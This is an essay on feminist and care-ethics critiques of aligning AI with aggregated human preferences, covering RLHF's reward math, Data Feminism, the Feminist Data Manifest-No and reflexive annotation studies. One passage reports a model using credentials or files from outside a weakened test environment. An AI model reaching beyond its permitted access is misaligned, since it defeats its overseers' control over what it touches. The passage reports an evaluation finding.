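# Feminist and Care-Ethics Alternatives to Aligning AI with Aggregated Preferences

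## What preference-based alignment assumes and why feminists object

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act in accordance with human intentions, preferences or values. In the most common method, people choose which of two outputs they prefer, and developers combine many such choices into a single score and train the system to produce outputs that score well. Feminist scholars and care ethicists object that this method hides the power of whoever sets the questions and separates judgements from the circumstances in which people made them. They also object that it doesn't account for the dependence of children, patients and others whose welfare rests with someone else. Much of their case comes from feminist philosophy of the 1980s, and some alignment researchers have reached parts of it in other ways.

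Preferences are only one possible alignment target, the thing that an AI system should match. Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) distinguishes six: instructions, expressed intentions, the preferences that behaviour reveals, the preferences a person would hold if rational and informed, interests, and values. Revealed preferences are appealing largely because they are convenient. Gabriel notes that they rely on data an AI system can get and that welfare economists have studied them closely.

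### How comparisons become a score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) begins with a language model that has already learned to predict text. Such a model writes fluently, but it also reproduces whatever harmful or biased speech its training text contained. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, divides the correction into four steps:

1. Annotators, usually paid workers, rank several outputs by some criterion, such as helpfulness or harmlessness.
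2. Where several annotators judged the same outputs, the developer combines their answers, for instance by majority vote.
3. The developer uses the results to fit a reward model, which can give any output a score.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely.

Direct preference optimisation, a popular variant, skips the last two steps and adjusts the language model on the comparisons themselves.

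The reward model usually rests on the Bradley-Terry formula, which comes from the statistics of paired comparisons. Each output has a reward, r. The probability that a person prefers A to B is the logistic function of the difference between the two rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

When the rewards are equal, the probability is one half, and it approaches one as A's lead grows. The formula is a special case of Boltzmann rationality, a model of individual choice in which the probability of a choice is proportional to the exponential of its expected utility. The model describes someone who usually picks the better option but sometimes picks a worse one. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls it the most common model of its kind in alignment research.

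Suppose that 100 annotators compare A with B and 80 of them prefer A. The odds are 0.8 to 0.2, or 4 to 1, so the fitted gap between the rewards is the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. The gap does not record who the other 20 are or why they objected. The developer may keep their identities in the raw data, but the language model trains on the reward, which omits them. One wavering person who compared the pair 100 times and chose A 80 times would produce the same gap, so the fitted reward does not distinguish a divided public from a hesitant individual.

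### What the score leaves out

Now suppose that each of the 80 gains one unit of welfare if the system behaves as in A, and each of the 20 loses ten. Total welfare changes by 80 − 200, or minus 120, but training still pushes towards A. If the 20 lost only one unit each, the total would be plus 60, but the reward gap would still be 1.39, because pooled comparisons of this kind don't record how strong each preference is.

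A utilitarian could make this complaint as strongly as any feminist, and it has technical remedies. Annotators can report how strongly they feel, and developers can fit separate rewards for separate groups. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists several methods that make the aggregation rule explicit, including MaxMin-RLHF, which trains for the group that fares worst. If the 20 formed a separate group, that method would favour B. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) discusses work by Gölz and colleagues that measures how far an alignment method can fall short of the utilitarian optimum. Comparing one person's loss with another's remains hard, but the fault lies in the data, and better data would do much to correct it.

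Better data would not help with adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting to limited or unjust options. For example, the prompt might come from a woman exhausted by a full-time job and all of the housework. Output A gives her tips on managing her time, and output B suggests that her husband do half the housework. Annotators who have never seen housework divided may sincerely and strongly prefer A. Gabriel draws on the economist Amartya Sen, who observed that people with little opportunity or hope "may be more easily reconciled to deprivations" than others. An AI system that satisfies such preferences can help perpetuate the discrimination that produced them.

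Alignment researchers do not dispute this point. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are an insufficient target, partly because people adapt their preferences to their circumstances. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) extends the worry to AI's own influence on preferences, arguing that if satisfied preferences are the only measure of success, a system that respects people's choices scores no better than one that has shaped what they want. But any remedy requires somebody to decide which preferences are adaptive, and a developer who overrules poor women on what they want shows them much the same disrespect that feminists complain of.

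Whoever ran the exercise had already written the question, picked A and B as the options, recruited the 100 annotators and chosen how to combine their votes before anyone answered. Coyne distinguishes three roles that annotators may have. They may extend the designers' own judgement, in which case the designers can overrule them at will. They may give evidence about a fact or about what their community finds acceptable. Or they may have some real authority to decide, which Coyne says requires a random or representative sample and the designers' consent. A company that tests annotators against its own answer key is using them to extend its own judgement, regardless of what it tells the public about human values.

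A more representative panel would partly answer this objection, since more panelists might then agree with the 20. But it would not change the question or the two options. The 20 might have proposed some output C that nobody showed them.

### Care ethics and situated knowledge

Care ethics is a moral theory that starts from relationships, dependence and the meeting of needs, whereas most rival theories start from general rules or total welfare. The psychologist Carol Gilligan's *In a Different Voice* (1982) was an early and influential statement of it. Lawrence Kohlberg's scale of moral development had ranked reasoning from abstract principles highest. Gilligan heard many women reason instead about who would get hurt and who was responsible for whom, and she denied that this was a lesser stage. Later writers, including Nel Noddings and Joan Tronto, worked out what good care requires. A care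 ethicist considering the 80 and the 20 would ask what the 20 need and who is responsible for them before counting votes.

Situated knowledge is the view that people's social position always shapes the knowledge they produce. Donna Haraway argued for it in the 1988 essay "Situated Knowledges", which criticised the pretence of seeing everything from no particular position. Haraway held that people who acknowledge the position behind their partial view can be more objective than people who conceal it, so she did not consider all views equally good. Later work such as Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein's *Data Feminism* shares this idea. In annotation, it draws attention to positionality, the social position and experience that shape how a person judges a given case. If annotators split 80 to 20, the 20 may have noticed something that the 80 had no occasion to learn.

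Developers often check the quality of annotations by measuring how well annotators agree. Coyne points out that this makes sense if everyone is tracking a single standard, but not if the aim is to represent a population whose views really do differ. Reflexive annotating, in which annotators examine the standpoint they judge from, is one attempt at an alternative.

### A critique from inside alignment research

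Zhi-Xuan and colleagues attack preference-based alignment without starting from feminism. They describe a "preferentist" approach made up of four theses, and reject them all:

- Human behaviour approximately maximises the satisfaction of preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent.
- Rational agency consists in maximising expected utility, and researchers should design and analyse AI systems by that standard.
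- An AI system aligned with one person acts so as to maximise the satisfaction of that person's preferences.
- An AI system aligned with several people acts so as to maximise the satisfaction of their aggregate preferences.

Few researchers would accept all four views, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present them as a cluster and say that most approaches assume two or more. They object to the account of behaviour on the grounds that people construct preferences from reasons and values, some of which they cannot rank on a single scale. A parent torn between a job and a sick child, for example, may have no common measure for comparing the two. They object to expected utility theory on the grounds that a rational agent need not have one globally coherent set of preferences, and that the theory does not specify which preferences are acceptable. Matching one person's reward function assumes preferences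 that are "static, complete, acontextual, and asocial". Aggregation tends to confuse a judgement that an output meets a particular norm with an overall preference for that output.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues that an annotator who picks the more helpful of two answers is judging how good each is as an answer of a certain kind, and that this choice may reveal nothing about what the system's users want.

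Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning AI systems with normative standards suited to their social roles instead of with preferences. A general-purpose assistant should match the ideal of a good assistant, and a system with a narrower job should match criteria specific to that job. All relevant stakeholders should negotiate the standards, and there should be many systems with different standards instead of one that serves humanity's summed preferences.

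This goes a good way towards the feminist position. It restores context, because a role has a setting and duties attached, and it gives the 20 a say before training starts. Two difficulties remain from a feminist point of view. First, a standard of good assistance borrowed from secretarial or domestic work could bring along the expectation of cheerful deference that women have spent a century trying to escape. Second, some of the people with the most at stake cannot negotiate. An infant or a person with advanced dementia, for example, cannot bargain over the standards of a care robot.

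### An audit of 94 papers

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, tried to measure how widely alignment researchers share preferentist assumptions. They began with four heavily cited papers on training language models and other systems from human feedback, and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them. They discarded those that mentioned value alignment only in passing, which left 94. Two co-authors read each paper and scored it on 13 questions, such as whether it defines value, whether it treats values as measurable, and whose values it refers to. One question separated "thin" accounts of value, which are purely instrumental and calculating, from "thick" ones, which describe values in their social setting.

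| What the papers do | Share of papers | How often raters agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither define nor describe values | 79% | 75.1% |
| Let preferences stand in for values | 82% | 85.5% |
| Use utility maximisation | 87% | 84.2% |
| Name no specific group whose values count | 91% | 80.1% |
| Treat values as measurable | 90% | 88.8% |
| Give a thin account of values | 66% | 52.8% |
| Treat values as static | 53% | 51.0% |

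The last two rows deserve little weight, since the raters agreed only about half the time. Smart and colleagues put overall agreement at around 85%, but their figures for the individual questions average about 70%. On whether a paper defines value, Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.22. The difference between 79% and, say, 70% therefore means little, though the general direction is hard to doubt.

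The sampling matters more, because all four starting papers concern learning from human feedback. Papers that cite them were likely to use preferences, and RLHF maximises a reward by design, as Smart and colleagues acknowledge. The 82% and 87% figures therefore describe the literature around RLHF better than they describe alignment research as a whole, and they cover papers only up to 2024.

An engineer might add that a paper on a faster training algorithm need not define human values. That is a fair defense of any single paper, but a weaker defense of a literature in which nine papers in ten don't specify whose values they mean. Some researchers have been candid about this. Smart and colleagues quote the paper on InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, which says that its procedure matched the preferences of "mostly our labelers and researchers".

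### Whether the answers are preferences at all

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, raise a problem that arises before preferences are aggregated. People often answer questions on which they have no opinion, or make one up on the spot. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies, one annotator scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

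Ghafouri and colleagues found their most striking result in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. They measured each annotator's consistency by comparing the spread of that person's ratings within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, with the spread in random sets of the same person's ratings. They then simulated panels of five annotators and called a prompt harmful when most of the panel rated it above 50. When they drew the panels only from the more consistent half of annotators, the majority label flipped for 17 prompts (18.6%). The more consistent half also gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average, so filtering made the verdicts stricter.

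Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether a reward model would improve as a result. *PluriHarms* (2026) also covers only English prompts and annotators based in the United States. Under the measure, someone who draws sharp distinctions between two prompts on the same theme will show a wide spread and count as inconsistent, so the filter may remove some of the close attention to particulars that care ethicists value. However, demographic and political traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so in this dataset at least the filter was not in effect removing one social group.

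The finding supports the feminist case by showing that judgements depend on wording and circumstance. It also complicates that case, because anyone who proposes listening more carefully to annotators, or to a wider range of them, has to show that the answers reflect settled judgements and were not produced just to fill in a form.

### Written principles, AI feedback and the best defence

As of 2026, developers combine human comparisons with several other signals. In constitutional AI, Anthropic gives a model a list of written principles, has it criticise and rewrite its own answers to follow them, and lets an AI system do much of the comparing. In OpenAI's deliberative alignment, a model that has been given the company's safety policy judges another model's reasoning and answers. Developers also reward results that a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests. But Ghafouri and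 colleagues still find human preferences central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation, and *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls RLHF the dominant paradigm.

A written principle can protect a minority that would lose a vote. A rule against demeaning disabled people, for example, applies even if most annotators enjoy a joke that breaks it. But someone still has to choose the principles. Anthropic's researchers said that they had picked their first set "in an ad hoc manner for research purposes". They later drew on sources including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, Apple's terms of service and principles gathered from the public. An AI rater trained on earlier human comparisons can also repeat their omissions. Smart and colleagues call the drift towards AI raters "alignment without humans".

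In the strongest defence of preference-based methods, *The Non-Ideal Turn in AI Alignment*, Pattison (2025) accepts that they are makeshift and considers this a strength. Pattison borrows the distinction between ideal and non-ideal theory from political philosophy. Ideal theorists, of whom John Rawls is the best known, hold that one must first work out what a perfectly just society would look like. Non-ideal theorists such as Sen and Charles Mills would start from present injustices and reduce them. Pattison argues that RLHF belongs with the non-ideal approach. Annotators say only which of two answers is better or less harmful, testers look for the worst outputs, and developers fix failures as they appear.

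Pattison adds that moving closer to an ideal can make matters worse. In a just world, perhaps, nobody would need to know an applicant's race or gender. But a hiring model that ignores both today still discriminates through proxies such as postcodes, and its developers can no longer detect it. Ideal theorists answer that small improvements can leave a society only slightly better off and unable to see a much better alternative. Pattison replies that the ideal itself will shift as AI changes society, and that alignment is more like climbing out of a pit, which can be done by many routes. In the version published in *Philosophy & Technology* in 2026, Pattison counts the lack of fixed principles and the constant updating as strengths for guiding moral progress among people who disagree.

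Feminists ought to find this defence harder to dismiss than most, because it uses terms familiar from feminist philosophy. Mills's best-known attack on ideal theory, "'Ideal Theory' as Ideology", appeared in the feminist philosophy journal *Hypatia*. But Mills was objecting to theories that leave out oppression and treat people as if their social position made no difference. Pattison deliberately sets that meaning aside and asks only whether a method needs a blueprint of perfect justice, which RLHF does not. By Mills's test, though, a reward model that treats 100 annotators as interchangeable is thoroughly idealised.

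RLHF can correct itself step by step only if the people in charge can see whom the last step hurt. In the worked example, the reward gap of 1.39 doesn't show this, and *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* observes that the training signal, once collected, stays fixed unless someone gathers more. The 20 must complain some other way and hope that the developer listens. *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (Schuster and Kilov, 2025) goes further, arguing that neither RLHF nor constitutional AI makes a system's answers politically legitimate where reasonable people disagree.

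Pattison concedes that ideal theory may still be needed for long-term planning, deep moral conflicts, and systems that should improve people's lives rather than just avoid harm. Comparing outputs may not settle what such systems should improve, so Pattison suggests looking to theories of justice, human capabilities or flourishing. Care ethicists would look to people's needs without waiting for a theory of perfect justice.

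## Data Feminism and the Feminist Data Manifest-No

Feminist data scholars also start from existing injustices. In *Data Feminism* (2020), Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein set out seven principles for people who work with data: examine power, challenge power, elevate emotion and embodiment, rethink binaries and hierarchies, embrace pluralism, consider context, and make labour visible. They were writing about data science rather than AI alignment, but a collection of human preferences is also a dataset, so the principles on power, pluralism and context apply to it directly.

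Their feminism is intersectional, meaning that it studies how sexism, racism, poverty and other forms of oppression combine. The legal theorist Kimberlé Crenshaw coined the term in the late 1980s after coming across *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors*, in which Emma DeGraffenreid, a Black woman, sued the company for discrimination. The judge threw out the case, reasoning that the company discriminated neither by race nor by sex because its factory employed Black men in industrial jobs and white women as secretaries. By considering race and sex separately, the judge could not detect discrimination against Black women in particular.

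An audit of a reward model can fail in the same way. Suppose the model correctly predicts the choices of 360 out of 400 white women, 90 out of 100 Black men, and 10 out of 20 Black women. Its accuracy looks tolerable for women (88%) and for Black annotators (83%), but for Black women it is 50%, no better than chance.

### Power, pluralism and context

D'Ignazio and Klein use "power" to mean an arrangement in which some groups have unearned advantages because people like them designed the systems that everyone lives under. Examining power means asking who does the work, whose goals take priority, and who benefits or is harmed. Alignment researchers seldom say whose goals take priority. Nine in ten of the papers that Smart and colleagues audited name no specific group whose values count.

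Asking who benefits can also reveal that some data was never collected. According to a 2017 statement from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, Black women were over three times as likely as white women to die from causes related to pregnancy or childbirth. When *USA Today* investigated in 2018, the country had no national system for tracking complications in childbirth, though it had one for hip replacements. Combining the existing records, however fairly, would not have filled that gap. Likewise, combining annotators' ratings cannot make up for the missing ratings of an output they were never shown.

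D'Ignazio and Klein's principle of embracing pluralism is that the most complete knowledge comes from combining perspectives, "with priority given to local, Indigenous, and experiential ways of knowing". Recruiting more annotators and averaging their answers does not give this priority, because each of 100 annotators contributes a hundredth of the result, even if one of them could lose a home because of the decision and the rest are hardly affected. Their chapter on pluralism, *Unicorns, Janitors, Ninjas, Wizards, and Rock Stars*, takes the Anti-Eviction Mapping Project in San Francisco as a model. According to a review in *American Scientist*, members of minoritized groups lead the kind of project they favour from the start, own the data and take part in the analysis, while data scientists act as facilitators.

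Priority could be treated as an unequal weight within an aggregate. If each of the 20 dissenting annotators in the earlier example counts five times, output B wins by 100 to 80. But this changes only the final count, and doesn't let the 20 choose the question or keep control of their answers. A harder problem is that somebody must decide who is most affected, and affected people disagree among themselves. One tenant may want a landlord's record made public while a neighbour fears retaliation.

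D'Ignazio and Klein believe that people with direct experience of inequality know better than the two of them do what to do next. This is also in tension with the problem of adaptive preferences, because people can get used to injustice. Two of the book's examples suggest that gathering evidence from many people can help. When the tennis player Serena Williams mentioned complications after giving birth, dozens of women posted similar stories, and what each might have put down to bad luck began to look like a pattern. At NASA's Langley centre, the engineer Christine Darden could see that men were being promoted faster. Gloria Champine, of the equal opportunity office, made a bar chart of gender and rank, and Darden got her promotion.

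Champine's chart was also an aggregate, so D'Ignazio and Klein evidently don't object to aggregation itself. The chart provided evidence of an injustice, and people then had to interpret that evidence and act on it, whereas RLHF treats the aggregate as the decision.

Considering context means asking how the numbers were produced. Since 1990 the Clery Act has required US colleges to publish statistics on campus crime. Three of D'Ignazio's journalism students noticed that Williams College, in rural Massachusetts, seemed to have an epidemic of sexual assault, while the far larger Boston University reported few cases. They compared the figures with anonymous surveys, interviewed survivors and concluded that the truth was closer to the reverse. Many of the colleges with high reported rates put more resources into supporting survivors. Colleges also compile their own figures and have financial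 reasons to keep them low. The official statistics and the surveys both had flaws, so the students' conclusion isn't certain, but it is more plausible than the ranking implied by the official statistics alone.

Preference data can mislead in the same direction. If annotators lose pay whenever they disagree with the majority, few will flag a demeaning answer, so the model will look safer when annotators are less free to object.

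### The turn to corporate power

Klein and D'Ignazio (2024), in *Data Feminism for AI*, revise the principles for a changed industry. In 2020 they worried mainly about the shortage of women and other minoritized people in data science. Since then they have had to contend with what they call the near-total "capture" of AI research by corporations, and they now argue that examining power must include economic power. Landlords, for example, can buy software that rates applicants from eviction, arrest and credit records, but tenants have no comparable tool for looking up a landlord's unfair evictions or neglected repairs. Klein and D'Ignazio would build tools for tenants. Aligning the existing software more closely with its users' preferences would only make it serve landlords better.

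Klein and D'Ignazio suggest two more principles. One concerns the environment, since people in the Global South bear much of the damage from data centres that mostly serve richer users elsewhere. The other concerns consent, and starts from Planned Parenthood's definition of consent as freely given, reversible, informed, enthusiastic and specific. They note that many feminists find consent too individual a standard, and suggest that AI may need collective forms of it.

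Klein and D'Ignazio caution that participation can be tokenistic, extractive or underfunded, or come too late to change anything. They praise a study led by Maria Antoniak, in which researchers asked pregnant people and healthcare providers about their ideas and fears for a possible chatbot before anyone had built one. The study produced a set of values to guide later work, which is close to what alignment researchers would call written principles. D'Ignazio also involved users early when she worked with activists on a classifier for news of feminicide. Klein and D'Ignazio admit that early involvement is much harder with large language models, because only organisations with vast amounts of data and computing power can train one.

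### Present and future harms

Klein and D'Ignazio write "alignment" in quotation marks. They group moral "alignment" with the "future hypothetical harm" that powerful people sound the alarm over, such as robots developing nuclear weapons. They contrast these people with researchers, many of them women, queer people or people of colour, who were documenting harms already under way. For example, Joy Buolamwini, a Black computer scientist, used her own face to show how inaccurate facial recognition software was, while police departments were using such software.

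This description of alignment research is too narrow. RLHF is alignment research, and it shapes how chatbots treat people today. The complaint applies better to work on the risk that humans lose control of powerful AI.

In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) collect the complaints that critics of existential-risk research and alignment researchers make about each other. The critics say that existential-risk research draws money and attention away from people who are already suffering, makes companies' products sound impressively powerful, and comes from a homogeneous group of affluent, highly educated white men. Alignment researchers reply that these critics dismiss the risk of losing control of AI without sound arguments, and often with ridicule. Bristow and colleagues trace much of the quarrel to a disagreement about how likely uncontrollable AI agents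 are. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that nobody has to choose between addressing present harms and addressing loss of control, because responsible regulation has to deal with both.

The claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms is partly testable. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about existential risk, others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read none. The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which still worried people more. In the second experiment, people who read them rated the impact of immediate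 harms 0.42 points lower out of ten, but this difference just missed significance after correction for multiple tests, and the larger third experiment found no such drop.

That is good evidence against a simple distraction effect on the public. The feminists were mainly concerned with funders and regulators, though, and the evidence reveals little about them, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Still, the claim that these institutions are distracted needs its own evidence. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) challenges that claim step by step, arguing that even if warnings of extinction did increase investment in AI, it would not follow that the investment took anything away from work on present harms.

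In December 2025, *Humanity in the Age of AI* dismissed existential risk as speculative, on the grounds that neither recursive self-improvement nor strategic misalignment had appeared. That argument is now out of date. In November 2026 the independent evaluator METR, in its assessment of AI research at Anthropic, estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. The same month, Help Net Security reported that one Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, had used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened test environment in 39% of scenarios. Its successor did so in 3.1%.

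The problem no longer seems hypothetical, since testers can measure it, though neither finding amounts to a takeover. The feminist question about power also applies here, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The public therefore depends on a company's discretion for its knowledge of future risks too.

### Do models reproduce the status quo?

Klein and D'Ignazio call predictive and generative models "status quo machines" for three reasons. The models need so much data that small, careful collections cannot shape them. Their data come from an unequal past. The models also generate output from the centre of a probability distribution, whereas feminists hold that outliers are more revealing.

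A mathematical proof refuted this as a limit on what AI can produce in 2026. In November, the newsletter *Understanding AI* reported that the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge had released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. The next day, after several independent checks, the communities behind the proof-checking language Lean and its library Mathlib certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The conjecture, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859, so no model could have copied the proof from its training data.

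Mathematics has a checker, though, which can reward an improbable answer for being right. No such checker exists for the division of housework, where the reward comes from what annotators prefer, and there RLHF can make the status quo more dominant than it was in the data. Developers usually add a penalty, with strength β, for straying from the original model. The best trade-off between reward and penalty multiplies the original odds of A over B by e^(gap/β). With 80 annotators out of 100 preferring A, the gap is 1.39. If the original model was equally likely to give either answer, then:

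- at β = 1, it ends up giving A 80% of the time;
- at β = 0.5, the odds are 16 to 1, or 94%;
- at β = 0.1, a common setting, the odds exceed a million to one.

Training rarely reaches this optimum, but it moves towards it, and an answer that a fifth of annotators preferred can almost disappear. The charge that models favour the centre is therefore truer of preference training than of plain text prediction, which reproduces rare views at roughly their original frequency. Klein and D'Ignazio don't think this tendency is inevitable. Borrowing an idea from the media scholar Wendy Chun, they suggest treating biased output like a climate forecast, which people make so that they can change the outcome it predicts.

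### The Manifest-No and three of its declarations

In August 2019 Marika Cifor and Patricia Garcia brought feminist data scholars together for a workshop at the University of Michigan. The result was the Feminist Data Manifest-No (2019), which they wrote with eight others: Anita Say Chan, T.L. Cowan, Anna Lauren Hoffmann, Lisa Nakamura, Jasmine Rault, Jennifer Rode, Niloufar Salehi and Tonia Sutherland. Each of its 32 declarations takes the form "We refuse … We commit …". The Manifest-No concerns data in general and proposes no alignment target, so what follows about preference datasets is inference.

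The Manifest-No's first declaration rejects the assumption that risk and harm mean the same thing for everyone, everywhere and at all times. Suppose a chatbot encourages users to share their location with their family. Ninety-five annotators rate the harm at 1 out of 10, and five who have fled violent partners rate it at 10. The average is 1.45, so the answer passes. A dataset that followed the declaration would keep the five ratings separate and record the circumstances behind them. MaxMin-RLHF, which trains for the worst-off group, comes close. But it has to compare scores between groups, and on a strict reading the declaration denies that one person's 10 means the same as another's. A developer who accepted the strict reading would have to replace the common scale with discussion or firm limits.

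In its ninth declaration, the Feminist Data Manifest-No commits to making "no" a real option in online dealings with data-driven products. In annotation, that would mean letting people reject both outputs and counting their rejections. Suppose 30 of 100 annotators refuse to choose, and the other 70 split 56 to 14. The odds are still 4 to 1 and the reward gap is still 1.39, so an ordinary Bradley-Terry model gives the same result as if all 100 had chosen and split 80 to 20.

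The fifteenth item of the Feminist Data Manifest-No adopts the same five-part standard of consent that Klein and D'Ignazio later discussed. If consent must be specific, a company could not train a hiring tool on comparisons collected for a cooking assistant. If it must be reversible, annotators could withdraw their answers, but deleting a row from a dataset doesn't remove its influence on a model already trained on it. The developer would have to retrain the model or find a reliable way to remove that influence. Freely given consent is even harder to secure when annotators need the fee to pay their rent.

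### What refusal offers once systems are in use

One objection is that refusal gives no guidance about systems already in use, such as a chatbot that will answer a suicidal teenager regardless of who refuses. Refusal can also backfire, because if the 20 dissenters withdraw, the remaining annotators are unanimous and the fitted gap between A and B grows without limit. Klein and D'Ignazio describe the same bind as a "paradox of exposure", in which the people who would gain most from being counted are also in the most danger from it.

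Sutherland, Cifor and colleagues (2023), in *The Feminist Data Manifest-NO*, describe refusal as "generative" and give examples of it in practice. The Pollution Reporter app, which Indigenous researchers and colleagues designed in Toronto, links pollution from an Ontario oil refinery to its health effects and lets residents report incidents. It collects no data about the residents. Rault and Cowan had agreement from the collector, the photographer and their own universities' ethics boards to put a collection of queer and trans performance materials online, but decided not to because they did not have consent from everyone named or pictured. The Manifest-No also commits its authors to entering "ethically compromised spaces" such as industry and trying to change them.

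The app is the best of these replies because its designers refused one kind of data and still found a way to act on a refinery that was already running. The declaration that refuses to hear that reform is "too slow, too expensive" rejects the objection without answering it. None of the examples helps a developer decide what the chatbot should tell the teenager. They show how to treat people decently while gathering data, which constrains alignment work but doesn't give it a target.

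### A feminist AI stack

Feminists have argued over refusal for decades. In 1998 Alison Adam, a feminist scholar of AI, recalled being asked what a fighter plane designed by a feminist would look like. Adam's first instinct was to say that feminists don't design fighter planes, but Adam recognised that this answer abandons the political project where people cannot meaningfully refuse. Aditi Pillai retells the story in Bot Populi's *From Pipe Dream to Pipelines*, published in October 2026, and argues that complete refusal of AI is rarely viable for people in the Global South. Pillai calls instead for a feminist AI "stack", meaning every layer on which an AI system depends, including energy grids, cloud services, the ownership of computing power, and intellectual property and trade law.

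This takes the principle of examining power much further than diversifying the annotators would. Building at that scale is difficult, however. *The (Im)possibility of Autonomous Feminist Infrastructures* draws sobering lessons from an attempt to build just one feminist server. Local ownership also does not guarantee that the public benefits. Awonusi (2026), in *The grid inside the grid*, welcomes the prospect of African developers training models on African servers, but warns that the electricity deals behind the continent's new "AI factories" may create private islands of power inside public grids. Kamran (2026), in *For AI to work for us, it will have to stop pretending*, doubts whether an ethical and feminist AI is possible at all.

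Smaller projects already exist. El Salto's *Contra la lógica de Silicon Valley, inteligencia artificial feminista* (2026) describes a feminist research network in Latin America and the Caribbean that develops tools by and for communities. Ownership would let such communities choose an alignment target, but the members of a cooperative with its own chips and power supply could split 80 to 20 over that choice as easily as any panel of annotators.

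## Two studies that change how human judgements are collected

Most of the objections so far concern existing data. Two groups of researchers have tried collecting data differently. One asked crowd workers to explain how their own lives had shaped each judgement, and the other let annotators rewrite the categories they were using.

The first project grew out of a critique of RLHF. In *Nothing Comes Without Its World*, Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues (2024) argued that values are situated, meaning that people's circumstances affect how they interpret a value, how they pursue it and how they rank it against other values. For example, a crowd worker under acute stress might ask a language model for advice and choose a sympathetic answer over one with practical coping strategies. Developers who train on that choice would teach the model to prefer sympathy in general, even for people who need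 the practical advice. Arzberger and colleagues therefore called for "situated annotation", which would record people's circumstances and reasons along with their choices.

### Strong objectivity in an annotation task

The philosopher of science Sandra Harding argued in the 1990s that the usual idea of objectivity is too weak. Scientists check their results for bias but seldom check the assumptions that made a question seem worth asking, because colleagues from similar backgrounds share those assumptions. Her alternative, which she called strong objectivity, requires researchers to examine their own social position as critically as their evidence, and to start from the lives of people whom the dominant account overlooks.

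Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026), in *Label from Somewhere*, turned this idea into a task for crowd workers, which they call reflexive annotating. They adapted its three tiers from the Social Identity Map, a tool that helps qualitative researchers think about their own positions:

1. Workers describe their ethnicity, gender and ability.
2. They note how each of these has helped or hurt them, for instance at school or at work.
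3. They rate the fairness of two short texts. They then reread the texts, highlight the passages that seem fair or unfair, tag each passage with the parts of their identity that influenced them, and briefly explain why.

One text was a job advert for a secretary, which required "impeccable grooming" and encouraged women to apply because of their multitasking. The other advertised luxury skincare. Thirty people did the task on the platform Prolific, taking 32 minutes on average and earning £9 an hour. Five of them also gave hour-long interviews.

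The relevant part of a person's identity changed between the texts. One Black woman tagged gender when she objected to the vacancy's mention of a male-dominated executive team, and ethnicity when she objected that the skincare advertisement treated non-white skin as inferior. This evidence is limited because the texts had different subjects and the first tier had just prompted her to think about gender and ethnicity. The advertisement printed in the paper's appendix also does not mention skin colour and lacks phrases that participants quote, such as "flawless fairness", so readers cannot compare her objection with the words she saw.

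Some workers reconsidered their first judgements. Another Black woman called the vacancy "very fair", then noticed that its requirement for native English could exclude bilingual people who speak it perfectly. An ordinary pipeline would have recorded only her first judgement. But Arzberger and colleagues report no second round of ratings, and they had no comparison group that rated the texts without doing the exercise. They can show that reflection sometimes changes what people say, but not how often it does or whether the later judgement is better.

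The task was also unpleasant for some workers. One man found it emotional to remember his childhood, and a white woman said she felt guilty about her privilege. Others put in little effort, and one explanation was just the word "Women". Arzberger and colleagues interpret such answers as strategic withdrawal, a choice not to invest more of oneself. They may be right, but haste or confusion could produce the same answers, and most of the workers were not interviewed.

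Harding's demand applies most to the people who frame the questions. Here the researchers chose the texts, picked fairness as the value to judge and supplied a definition of it. They do describe their own position. They are mostly white and work in Western European universities, and none relies on crowd work for income. Still, the workers had to relive painful memories for £9 an hour.

### What reflection costs

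At £9 an hour, 32 minutes comes to £4.80 per person, or £2.40 per text. Collecting 100,000 such judgements would cost £240,000 in wages and take nearly 27,000 hours. If an ordinary comparison takes one minute at the same wage, 100,000 of them would cost £15,000.

The first figure overestimates the cost of a long project, because workers need the introduction only once. If it takes up half of the 32 minutes, each further text costs about £1.20. A large AI company could afford either price. Reading the answers would be harder. Two researchers coded every response by hand, which would be impractical for 100,000 responses. A developer would probably have a language model summarise the explanations, and the summaries could lose the details that the exercise was meant to preserve.

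Arzberger and colleagues suggest using the method only for high-stakes or morally complex cases. Using it on 1% of the 100,000 texts would cost a developer £2,400 in wages. But somebody would still have to decide which texts are morally complex, and that may be hard to tell from a quick read, because one worker thought the vacancy looked "very fair" at first glance and later found a problem with it.

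### Fixed demographics and the case against identity

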